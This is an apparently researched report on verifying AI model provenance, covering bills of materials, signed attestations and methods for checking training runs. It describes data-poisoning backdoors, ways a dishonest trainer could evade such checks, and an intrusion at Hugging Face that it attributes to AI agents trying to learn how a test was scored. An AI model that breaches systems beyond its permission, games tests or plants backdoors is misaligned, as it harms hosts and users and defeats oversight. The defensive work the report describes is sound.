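The draft has a dataset template with seven main fields and a model template with eight, but only the identifying details are compulsory in each. The field for a dataset's composition and provenance is "recommended", and the field for a model's training is "optional". A developer could therefore conform to the basic template by publishing a document that identifies its model but contains no information about the training data.

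Amironesei and Dunietz made the templates this loose to suit every kind of organisation, and they supplement them with stricter "profiles". Their default profile for datasets makes the composition and provenance field compulsory. Within that field, however, the data's sources are only recommended, and a developer with too many to list may describe the kinds of source instead. The chain of custody (which organisations handled the data, and in what order) and a cryptographic signature are optional. A customer or certifier can make any of these compulsory, and the chain of custody would be a good first choice for integrity purposes.

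The draft also does not cover the parts of the finished product beyond the model, such as filters and prompts, because NIST considers documentation practices for whole systems less mature. A document that follows the draft therefore provides little evidence for the fifth claim, that the deployed system is the model in the record.

### Filling in the entry

Suppose the company with the programming assistant starts from a base model that it downloaded. It fine-tunes this model on the 50,000 examples it bought and on another 20,000 that it generated with a second company's chatbot. The core of its bill of materials might look like this:

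| Field | Entry | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Name, version, hash of the final weights | First-hand |
| Fine-tuning | Method, settings, dates, code version | First-hand |
| Base model: identity | Name, version and producer | Repeated from the download page |
| Base model: file | Hash of the file as downloaded | First-hand |
| Base model: training data | "Public web pages and code up to mid-2025, filtered for quality" | Repeated from the producer's model card |
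| Purchased data: file | Hash, 50,000 examples, date received | First-hand |
| Purchased data: origin | "Written and reviewed by contracted programmers" | Repeated from the vendor |
| Synthetic data: generation | Prompts, settings, dates, filters applied | First-hand |
| Synthetic data: generating model | Name and version shown by the chatbot's provider | Repeated from the provider |
| Generating model: lineage | Base model and training data | Unknown |

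The level of detail for synthetic data goes beyond the G7 list and follows *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes that developers save the prompt and random seed used to generate synthetic data, and record the date of each cleaning step and the name of the person who carried it out.

Half of these entries identify files and describe the company's own work, so the company has first-hand knowledge of them and an auditor can compare them with its logs. The other half describe data that somebody else could have poisoned. For example, the description of the purchased file as "written and reviewed by contracted programmers" may be true even though the file contains ten bad examples.

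The third column is an addition to the G7 elements, none of which records whether the author knows an entry first-hand or is repeating a supplier. The G7 list does distinguish the author of the bill from the producer of each component. Adding the column would take a developer very little work, and it would keep a supplier's guess from being taken as fact after two or three companies have copied it.

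### A base model that went unnamed

Cursor, a US company that makes a widely used programming tool, launched the coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), attributed the model's quality to the company's "first continued pretraining run". The phrase implies that Cursor further trained an existing model, but the post did not name one.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic, where the model's identifier included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to disclose the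 model "a miss", and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms the use of Kimi K2.5 and explains why the company chose it.

The two news reports also differ on how much of Composer 2 comes from Kimi. Both cite Cursor employee Lee Robinson for a figure of about a quarter, but VentureBeat applies it to total computing power and The Decoder to pre-training. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership, but VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not at first have met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

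Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had tampered with Kimi K2.5. But if someone had warned of a backdoor in it that week, Cursor's customers would not have known that the warning applied to them. They learned of the base model from a revealing name in traffic that Cursor had neglected to block, and Cursor soon blocked it.

The omission could also have misled other developers. A developer who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text from Composer 2 in those first days would not have known that the student and teacher shared a base model, which is the main condition for subliminal learning. The developer would therefore have had no reason to check for transmitted traits, although it is uncertain whether any would have survived Cursor's extensive further training.

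Naming the base model fills in only one field of the documentation. The technical report describes the data for continued pre-training as a large mix dominated by code but doesn't list the datasets. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor hasn't disclosed its additional training data either.

### How complete and accurate the documents are

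Erfan and colleagues measured how much information a bill of materials contains when a program compiles it from public sources. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. An open-source tool collected each model's metadata, model card and links, and put them in a CycloneDX file. The files always contained the required fields, but descriptions, limitations, safety assessments and other AI-specific information were often sparse or missing.

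Complete required fields are weak evidence of good documentation, because those fields hold little more than the file's basic structure and the model's identity. The tool can fill them in for almost any model, even one whose developer has documented nothing. The researchers deliberately left gaps in place, so their results reflect what publishers put on the site, not what a careful developer could supply from its own records. They also checked only whether a field had content, not whether the content was true.

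The large companies also disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about their main models. Twenty indicators concern data. For each way of obtaining data, such as licensing it or generating it with a model, one indicator covers whether the developer discloses the five largest sources. Training data was among the most opaque topics in the index. Total scores averaged about 41 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

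IBM's score suggests that commercial secrecy does not rule out detailed disclosure, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. The average score was 58 in 2024, but the researchers then changed many indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. Some of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

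Accuracy is harder to measure, because someone has to establish the facts independently. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers led by Shayne Longpre, did this in 2023 for the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used in fine-tuning. They traced the datasets back to their original publications and compared the licences there with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for about 70% of the datasets, compared with about 30% after the researchers' tracing. Where a site did give a licence, it was wrong more than half the time.

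These figures are three years old, and a wrong licence is not a sign of poisoning. But the licence is one of the easiest fields to get right, since the author has usually published it and the uploader only has to copy it. The same uploaders were probably no more careful with fields that nobody could check, such as how annotators did their work. The repeated half of the worked entry above deserves the same suspicion.

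### What a written statement is good for

A document can state the five claims precisely enough for someone to check them, but it proves none of them on its own, since its author may be mistaken or lying. An investigator can use the author's name and the date to find someone to ask whether the record is authentic, and a signature, if there is one, makes authenticity easier to test. If a log shows a dataset that is missing from a list marked "complete", the list is false. A reviewer can use the dataset hashes to identify which files to inspect for harmful material. An auditor can compare the training settings with the logs or use them to repeat the training. Someone with access to a deployed model's weights can check them against the documented hash of the final weights to see whether the model is a different one, but a customer who can only send the model questions over the internet cannot.

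Some contradictions between a model and its documentation can be found just by querying the model. For example, if a model card gives January 2025 as the end of the training data, but the model can describe events from that summer without a search tool, either the card is wrong or somebody trained the model further. A description such as "Trained on a variety of public sources" is too vague to test this way.

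That kind of wording is the main reason to think documentation will become a formality. A compliance team can fill in every field without engineers changing what they do. Vague entries are least risky for the developer, and tools can already produce the document automatically. The findings on Hugging Face give this objection some support.

The usual reply is that a false statement in writing has legal consequences. Lawyers at the US firm Foley advise manufacturers to have AI vendors represent in the contract that their bills of materials and provenance records are "materially accurate and complete". They also recommend that the contract allow the manufacturer to audit the vendor if inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure, and require the vendor to update the records whenever it retrains the model or changes important data. Their example is an inspection system that starts missing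 defects after a vendor's update. Without records, the manufacturer cannot tell whether the cause is corrupted training data, a compromised model file or ordinary deterioration.

The word "complete" in that clause matters because a contract that covered only accuracy would give vendors a reason to write as little as possible. A promise of completeness makes an omission a breach too, so a vendor in Cursor's position would have had to name the base model or break the contract. Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements.

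Liability is a weaker safeguard for entries that a developer repeats from others. A cautious vendor will promise only that these are correct to the best of its knowledge, so Foley also recommends requiring vendors to impose the same duties on their own suppliers. These chains of contracts end at models and datasets that people give away, because a volunteer who uploads one has usually signed no contract with its users, and open licences commonly disclaim all warranties. Even where the contract is good, Foley warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough for high-stakes litigation or a forensic investigation unless someone independent can verify them.

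## Signed records from data source to deployed model

Developers can make a written statement checkable by tying it to the exact files it describes and signing the two together. If anyone later changes a file or the statement, the check fails. Such records are good evidence for the first claim, that the record is authentic, and for the fifth, that the deployed system is the model in the record. The company with the programming assistant, for example, wants an unbroken chain of records from its purchased and synthetic data to the model that answers its users.

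### Fingerprinting the data

Suppose the company splits its data into four files, or shards. A and B hold the purchased examples, and C and D hold the synthetic ones. It could hash each file and publish four hashes, but a large corpus may have millions of shards, so developers combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. The company joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result. It does the same for C and D, and then for the two results:

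h(AB) = H(H(A) + H(B))

h(CD) = H(H(C) + H(D))

root = H(h(AB) + h(CD))

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means writing one hash after the other. Changing one letter in any file changes the root.

The tree also lets the company prove with few hashes that a particular file belongs to the dataset. To prove that C belongs, the company gives an auditor C, H(D) and h(AB). The auditor hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and compares the result with the published root. The proof requires two extra hashes for a dataset of four files and only about 30 for a billion files, because each extra hash doubles the number of files the tree can cover.

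Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt the tree so that a developer can also prove that an item is absent, while revealing almost nothing else about the data. A secret key determines each item's place in the tree, which outsiders can check but not predict. If that place is empty, the item is not in the dataset. In their benchmark, a tree with 100 million entries took 96 seconds to build, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

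If researchers publish a poisoned document they found on the web, a developer could use such a proof to reassure its customers. But the proof covers only exact copies, because a copy with one extra space has a different hash. It also covers only the dataset the developer committed to, which may not be the one it trained on.

### Signing each step

The root fixes the data at one moment. To connect the data to the model, the company needs an attestation for each step, a signed statement that somebody carried out a named step on named inputs and got named outputs. in-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, provides a common format. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a statement as having one or more subjects (here the output files, identified by hash), a predicate type (what kind of statement it is) and a predicate (the details, such as inputs and settings). The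 signed content goes inside a standard wrapper called DSSE.

The company's chain could have four attestations:

| Step | Inputs, identified by hash | Output, identified by hash |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Vendor's file, chatbot output | Dataset root R1 |
| Filtering | R1, filter code | Filtered dataset root R2 |
| Fine-tuning | R2, base model, training code, settings | Final weights W |
| Packaging | W, system prompt, chat template, content filters | Release manifest M |

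Each step's output must appear as an input to the next step. If someone slipped 500 examples into the data after filtering, the data's root would no longer be R2, and a check before training would fail. The company can also sign a policy that lists the required steps, their order and the people or machines allowed to sign each one. The check would then also fail if the filtering record were missing.

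All of this assumes that the attestations are true. An engineer could enter R2 in the record while training on something else, and the signature would still be valid. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades how hard a software producer has made such falsification. Level 1 of its build track requires only that a record of the build exist. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the engineer controls.

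Level 3 would stop the engineer in this example from forging the signature, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate record of the training data. Even at Level 3, SLSA treats the list of a build's dependencies as best effort, and Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training data to a dependency. A company that wants a reliable hash of the data has to go beyond SLSA and make the training platform calculate it from the files it loads.

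### Publishing the records

Long-lived signing keys get lost and stolen. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, lets developers sign without them. The signer creates a key pair for a single use and logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the account and typically expires after about ten minutes. The signer signs the file's hash, sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, and can then throw the key away. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log.

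The log is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator can only add entries. Altering an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could notice. The company therefore cannot quietly replace a record after an accident. It would also struggle to give one customer a doctored model under the same name and version number as everyone else's, because the customer can look for the signature in the public log. The company can also check the log for signatures in its name that its staff did not make.

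The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) applies this to models. Its tool signs a manifest of hashes for every file in a model's folder, so the signature covers configuration files as well as weights. The tool also works with keys from systems other than Sigstore. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes extending the manifest to datasets and combining it with SLSA records and AI bills of materials, so that people could use signed records to find models trained on a poisoned dataset.

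Signing a model takes little time. When Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a range of open models on a large server, models of 14 to 48 gigabytes took 1.4 to 2.2 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B, at almost 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

### Checking the chain

Before release, someone outside the training team should work backwards from M to R1, checking each signature, each log proof and each match between output and input. Once the assistant is in use, the company's servers hash the weights they load and compare the result with W. Nobody who can swap the weights must be able to control the system that runs this comparison. The comparison would probably miss the Eclypsium attack described earlier, which altered a running model, unless the company also checked the copy in memory.

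Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), of Intel Labs, automate the whole chain of signed records in *Atlas*. They designed it for developers who rent computing power and get models or data from hosting sites. They treat the computing provider, the hosting site and the developer as possible attackers, but trust the hardware, the verifiers and the service that runs the log.

In Atlas, a monitoring program runs beside each stage of the pipeline. It hashes everything that goes in or comes out and tracks changes to weights and settings. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. At the end of the stage, the program signs a record with a key created inside that area. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the data.

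Atlas stores these records in a format from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition developed the format to attach to a photograph or video a signed history of how it was made and edited. A model's history has much the same structure, but existing tools supported models so poorly that the Intel team wrote its own software library.

The team tested a prototype by fine-tuning two models: BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and a model that ranks search results. The prototype added less than 8% overhead during training, mainly from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half.

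Spoczynski and colleagues call these figures preliminary, and they base their security analysis on the system's design rather than on a test against an attacker. For a leading model whose training costs $300 million, 8% would add $24 million. The percentage may well fall as models grow. In *PAL*M* (2026), a comparable hardware-based system, the total overhead was at most about 2.3% for training, because training involves so much other computation, and around 40% for operations on datasets. A bigger obstacle for Atlas is that it does not yet fully support graphics chips, which do most of the computation in training large models, and the team leaves training across many machines to future work.

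### A gate for files from outside

Atlas produces evidence as a pipeline runs, but a company that downloads someone else's model also needs a rule for what to do when evidence is missing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every outside model, dataset or software package must pass before it enters a company's training or deployment systems.

The supplier provides training claims and release claims. The training claims are in-toto attestations, signed through Sigstore, that give hashes or versions of the data, code, software environment, settings and logs. The release claims are in a CycloneDX bill of materials and cover the file format, any embedded code, security scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate verifies the signatures, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks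 the file and writes an audit record.

In the paper's worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the supplier would have to fix. If the company also opens the file in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the model.

The four-page position paper reports no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on known attacks and measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of its rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so their plan to measure false alarms on clean files is just as important. For backdoored models, they plan to test how the gate handles poor provenance. A backdoored model with complete, correctly signed records, such as the programming assistant, is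 a harder case, and the gate as described would probably let it through.

### Quantised copies

People often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Volunteers and companies publish quantised copies of models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face and found that no publisher had recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

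The missing information was mostly about the software that did the conversion. Quantisation groups the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently. This can make the search choose a different scale, which changes the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get files with different hashes, and a verifier who finds a mismatch cannot tell whether tampering or rounding caused it.

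This problem is fixable. Liu and Tsai tested two files for each of four models whose publisher gives unusually full details. From those details alone, they recreated one of the eight files exactly. After adding two details missing from the model cards, they recreated seven on a standard PC processor. In their main tests, a single compiler setting made different machines produce matching results, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers would have to use and record that setting and specify the number format chosen for each part of the model. They would also have to publish, with its hash, any file of weight-importance statistics that guided the conversion, since Liu and Tsai could not recompute such a file exactly.

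A publisher could sign the quantised file instead. The signature would show who published the file, but not that it was faithfully derived from the original model.

### Prompts, templates and silent updates

A deployed system can have the right weights and still behave differently from the one testers approved. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show that templates, wrapper code and configuration files can change what users see while the signed weights stay the same. A chat template, for example, is a short file that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads, so someone who edits it can add an instruction to every conversation.

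The release manifest M in the example therefore includes the prompt, template and filters. Retrieval data, the documents the system looks up to help answer a question, is harder to record because it may change every day. The company could log a new Merkle root at each update and record which version the system used for each answer.

Customers who reach a model over the internet can't hash any of these files. If the provider replaces the model under the same name, customers may notice only that the answers have changed. *AEX* (2026) cites audits that compared the outputs of online services with those of the models they claimed to offer. Many services deviated from the reference model, and one audit of unofficial resellers found misidentified models and behaviour that drifted over time. *AEX* proposes signing each answer together with the request that produced it. A customer could later prove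 what the service returned, but the signature would not prove which weights produced it.

xAI's chatbot Grok shows why the prompt belongs in the record. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI's statement said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

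A signed record of the approved prompt's hash, automatically compared with the prompt the servers were sending to the model, would have exposed the change at the first comparison after 3:15. A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. If the servers had also refused any prompt without a reviewer's signature, the change would not have taken effect, unless the person who made it could switch off that check.

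xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Of these, the added checks deal most directly with what went wrong. Publication lets outsiders read and criticise the official prompt, but they can't confirm that Grok is using it. Someone who changed only the live system again would leave the GitHub copy untouched.

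### Hugging Face after the intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts millions of models, raised the same question of how anyone could know afterwards that the hosted files were still the originals. According to The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

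In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it had so far found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published software packages, stating that it had "verified" them "clean", according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The investigators fed a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline and identified the affected credentials. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical account of how the attacker got in and moved around.

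OpenAI has since found that its own agents probably carried out the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test they were taking was scored. This makes it less likely that they aimed to tamper with hosted models, but the evidence is indirect.

A log of the attacker's actions is better evidence if it is complete and the attacker could not edit it. The strongest check would compare the hosted files with hashes recorded before the intrusion and kept out of the attacker's reach. Some users will have such hashes. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) mentions that Hugging Face's documentation advises people who load models with custom code to pin a revision. The revision's identifier is a hash that depends on the files, so anyone who noted it earlier can check whether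 the files still match it. Publishers who signed their models and logged the signatures elsewhere can do the same. For models that nobody pinned or signed, outsiders mostly have to rely on Hugging Face's own records.

### Valid signatures on bad models

A signature shows who vouched for a file, but the signer can be wrong about it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes an early design from Microsoft in which developers check signed manifests for the data and software before training. This stops an attacker who alters a dataset after its creator signed it, but not the annotator who poisoned the programming assistant's data before the vendor signed it.

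Signers can also be dishonest, or someone can impersonate them. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. Sigstore's ten-minute certificates make a stolen key nearly useless, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can get a new certificate at any time. The log then helps only if the account's real owner checks it and notices the unauthorized entry.

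Omissions are even harder to detect, so signed records only partly support the second claim, that the record is complete. If the company left the filtering step out of its chain, the hashes on either side would not match and a verifier would see the gap. But the chain doesn't cover what happened to the data before the first record. A company could also train ten models, log only the one it intends to show to regulators, and deploy one of the others to customers who can't check the weights.

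### How many models carry a signature

Few published models are signed. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with their own keys, but studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that publishers used the feature for fewer than 2% of models on the site. Those studies predate the first full release of OpenSSF's model-signing tool, so the share may have grown. NVIDIA now signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with Meiklejohn's team on adding signatures.

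Signatures are more common in ordinary software, though by a smaller margin than one might expect. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded changes to source code and found signatures on 17.6%. Some of those signatures probably come from GitHub, which automatically signs changes that people make through its website.

The history of software packages also suggests that few people sign unless a site requires it or does it for them. Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, requires signatures. The Python Package Index made them optional, and its maintainers dropped the feature because few people used it and many of the signatures were impossible to verify. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore suggest that model hubs sign by default during upload, with the hub confirming the publisher's identity. This would probably increase signing quickly, but an intruder with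 enough control over the hub could then sign in any publisher's name, and the false signatures would go unnoticed in the public log until a publisher checked it.

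## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Signed records cannot stop an engineer from training on one dataset and recording the hash of another. A verifier can test the fourth claim, that the weights came from the stated data by the stated procedure, by loading a saved checkpoint, training on the data logged for the next part of the run, and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to learn enough from repeating a small part.

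This kind of check can reveal undeclared data, skipped work and edited weights, so it also supports part of the second claim, that the record is complete. It can't show whether the declared data was harmless. The ten bad examples in the programming assistant's file would pass, because the verifier would train on them again and get the same poisoned weights.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had other problems in mind. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and they wanted customers who outsource training to know that the work was done correctly. Their method has six steps:

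1. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, where one step processes one batch. The trainer also logs which items were in each batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If they were supposedly random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
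4. For each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier ranks the segments between checkpoints by how far the weights moved, and selects the few that moved furthest.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment and repeats its k steps with the logged data and settings.
6. The verifier accepts the log if, for every selected segment, distance(W′, W) ≤ δ.

Here W′ is the verifier's result, W is the logged checkpoint and δ is the tolerance. The distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

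Jia and colleagues select the largest weight changes because genuine updates tend to be small, while a thief who invents a training history will probably need a large jump somewhere. This is a sensible way to catch a thief, but an insider who slips a few poisoned examples into a genuine run may not cause a jump.

The third step is a problem for the company with the programming assistant. The company can log its own fine-tuning, but it downloaded the base model. Unless the model's producer publishes a proof of pre-training, the chain starts from weights whose origin nobody has checked.

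### Why the check needs a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same steps can give slightly different weights because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many calculating units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between chips and even between runs. The resulting differences carry over into the next step and can grow.

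The tolerance has to be large enough for an honest trainer to pass, which can let a dishonest one pass too. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests setting it to the average of a few updates, as a rule of thumb. A tolerance of that size could hide an extra training step on undeclared data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance, so a successful check shows that the logged step is plausible, not that it happened. Later papers showed that an attacker could forge acceptable logs with less computation than honest training requires.

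### Fixing the data in advance

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a trainer who did train the model but lies about the data, and who may use any feasible amount of computing power to support the lie. Such a trainer could look for a second, innocent dataset that appears to lead to the same weights, for example by writing examples that push a known checkpoint in the desired direction.

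To prevent this, the trainer must calculate the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + r)

H and the plus signs mean the same as in a Merkle tree, r is a number the trainer picks, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the training examples. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one example changes both. The trainer therefore cannot design an example for a particular checkpoint, because they can't know in advance which checkpoint will be trained on it.

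The second part of the method uses the model's memory of recent data. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

where loss measures the model's error. The score tends to jump just after the model has trained on d and then fades. A verifier can calculate it for 1% of the examples in each segment and see whether the peak comes at the right checkpoint. This only requires running the model, which is cheaper than training it. Choi and colleagues put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier goes on to repeat.

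The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The method detected logs that joined two different runs, including one with invented checkpoints to smooth over the join. It could also distinguish honest segments from segments in which the trainer had secretly left out some data.

The memory test cannot detect added data, because the verifier does not know which examples to look for. But a large addition makes the weights move unusually far, and the verifier can then confirm that something is wrong by repeating the segment. This worked when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, to a single segment. A trainer could hide the extra movement by leaving out as much data as it adds, which is one reason detecting omissions matters. The researchers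 concede that small additions in a few segments would go undetected and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments would be a small addition of this kind.

### The odds of checking the right segment

Suppose a trainer has altered one of a run's 1,000 segments, and a verifier repeats ten segments chosen at random. The chance that the altered segment is among the ten is 10/1,000, or 1%. With one altered segment, the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, so a 95% chance requires repeating 95% of the run.

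Detection is much more likely if the trainer has altered many segments. The formula for random samples of documents, 1 − (1 − p)^n, then applies, where p is the share of false segments and n is the number of checks. If 10% of the segments are false, ten checks give a 65% chance of detection and 29 checks give 95%. An attacker therefore has a reason to concentrate the poison in a few steps. If a verifier repeats a random 1% of all steps, the chance of detection is 92% when 250 undeclared documents are in 250 different steps, but 1% when they are all in one step.

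A single training step can do harm, at least in fine-tuning. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) studied one-step updates of four small language models in which part of the batch taught the model to refuse requests containing a trigger. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, the models refused 69% to 88% of requests with the trigger. They also refused 15% to 46% of ordinary requests, so this backdoor would have been easy to notice in testing.

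*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the arithmetic on very small networks. The trainer records statistics about the gradient (the adjustment the training algorithm calculates) for every batch, divides the run into segments of 50 steps, and commits to each epoch's checkpoints through a Merkle root. The verifier then repeats ten randomly chosen segments.

When a trainer skipped the last 10% of training and made up the record for it, 31% to 47% of runs passed, depending on the type of network. The formula predicts about 35%. With 30% of the run made up, 2% to 4% passed, and with half made up, none did. The system rejected every run with reversed gradients or poisoned labels, but these attacks affected every segment that the verifier could draw. The system would have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of detecting a single altered segment. It also wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of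 honest runs, depending on the network.

Checking segments that look suspicious can improve the odds of finding an altered one. If a verifier could narrow the 1,000 segments down to 50 that include the altered one, ten random checks among them would give a 20% chance of finding it. This only helps if the altered segment looks suspicious. In *SciCheck*, the verifier trains a reference model and looks for segments whose statistics differ from that model's. This detected strong interference with the gradients, but not made-up segments with statistics copied from real training. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, each statistical detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A verifier should therefore keep some checks random, especially since an attacker who knows the selection rule can tamper with segments it won't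 select.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier reveals the chosen segments one epoch at a time, the trainer can fake the rest of the run without being caught once it has seen all ten. The verifier also has to check that each segment begins with the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends with the released model. Otherwise the trainer could log an honest run and release a different model. The published design does not yet include this check.

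### Making each check stricter

Even if the verifier draws an altered segment, the segment will pass if its error is within the tolerance. In one of the *SciCheck* tests, the verifier drew a segment in which the trainer had run only 35 of the 50 steps. The error was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means none of the claimed movement took place. The tolerance was 0.65, so the segment passed.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to tighten the comparison for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. At regular intervals, the contractor saves the trained weights and the optimiser's state (running averages that some training algorithms need to continue). It commits to these files by publishing their Merkle root on a blockchain. A random draw then selects some of the intervals, and a committee repeats the training in them. The committee calculates the gradient at its own final weights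 and at the contractor's, using the same batch, and compares the two.

A single distance can hide a change to only a few weights. The committee therefore requires every percentile of the differences to stay below a limit. The researchers set these limits by repeating honest training on ten types of graphics chip, then tripled them for safety.

They tested four kinds of cheating, such as skipping part of a batch or training on altered data, and the check caught every instance in the intervals it examined. They also tested an attacker who knows the limits and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as those limits allow. This attack changed 86% of the targeted answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B without any check, and none with the gradient check.

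Their comparison with proof-of-learning shows how often an attack can fall within the older check's tolerance. When the verifier compared the weights after every step, the attack on Qwen3-4B never succeeded. It succeeded 31% of the time with checkpoints 400 steps apart, and every time with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. The researchers used their own version of proof-of-learning for this comparison, and they did not test every possible attack on their own method. In particular, they exclude attacks on the optimiser's state.

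Under *OVIG*, a committee that repeats 5% of the intervals still has only a 5% chance of selecting a single altered one. The contractor therefore pays a deposit and loses at least part of it if a check fails. Su and colleagues calculate that about $493 would be enough to deter cheating in their example, where the main motive is to save computing time. By their formula, the required deposit rises by about $21 for each extra dollar a contractor could gain from undetected cheating, so a backdoor worth $1 million to an attacker would require a deposit of about $21 million.

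If training were bitwise repeatable, an honest repetition would match to the last digit, so the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. The verifier could then detect even one altered weight in a selected segment, and longer segments would not weaken the check. The chance of selecting the one altered segment in 1,000 would still be 1%. Exact repetition across different chips also requires a lot of extra computation and storage. One method records how the original chip rounded its results so that another chip can round them the same way. In the *OVIG* comparison, this method's computing overhead was 4.75 times *OVIG*'s, and it had to store about 1,149 times as much evidence.

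### Checking while the run is in progress

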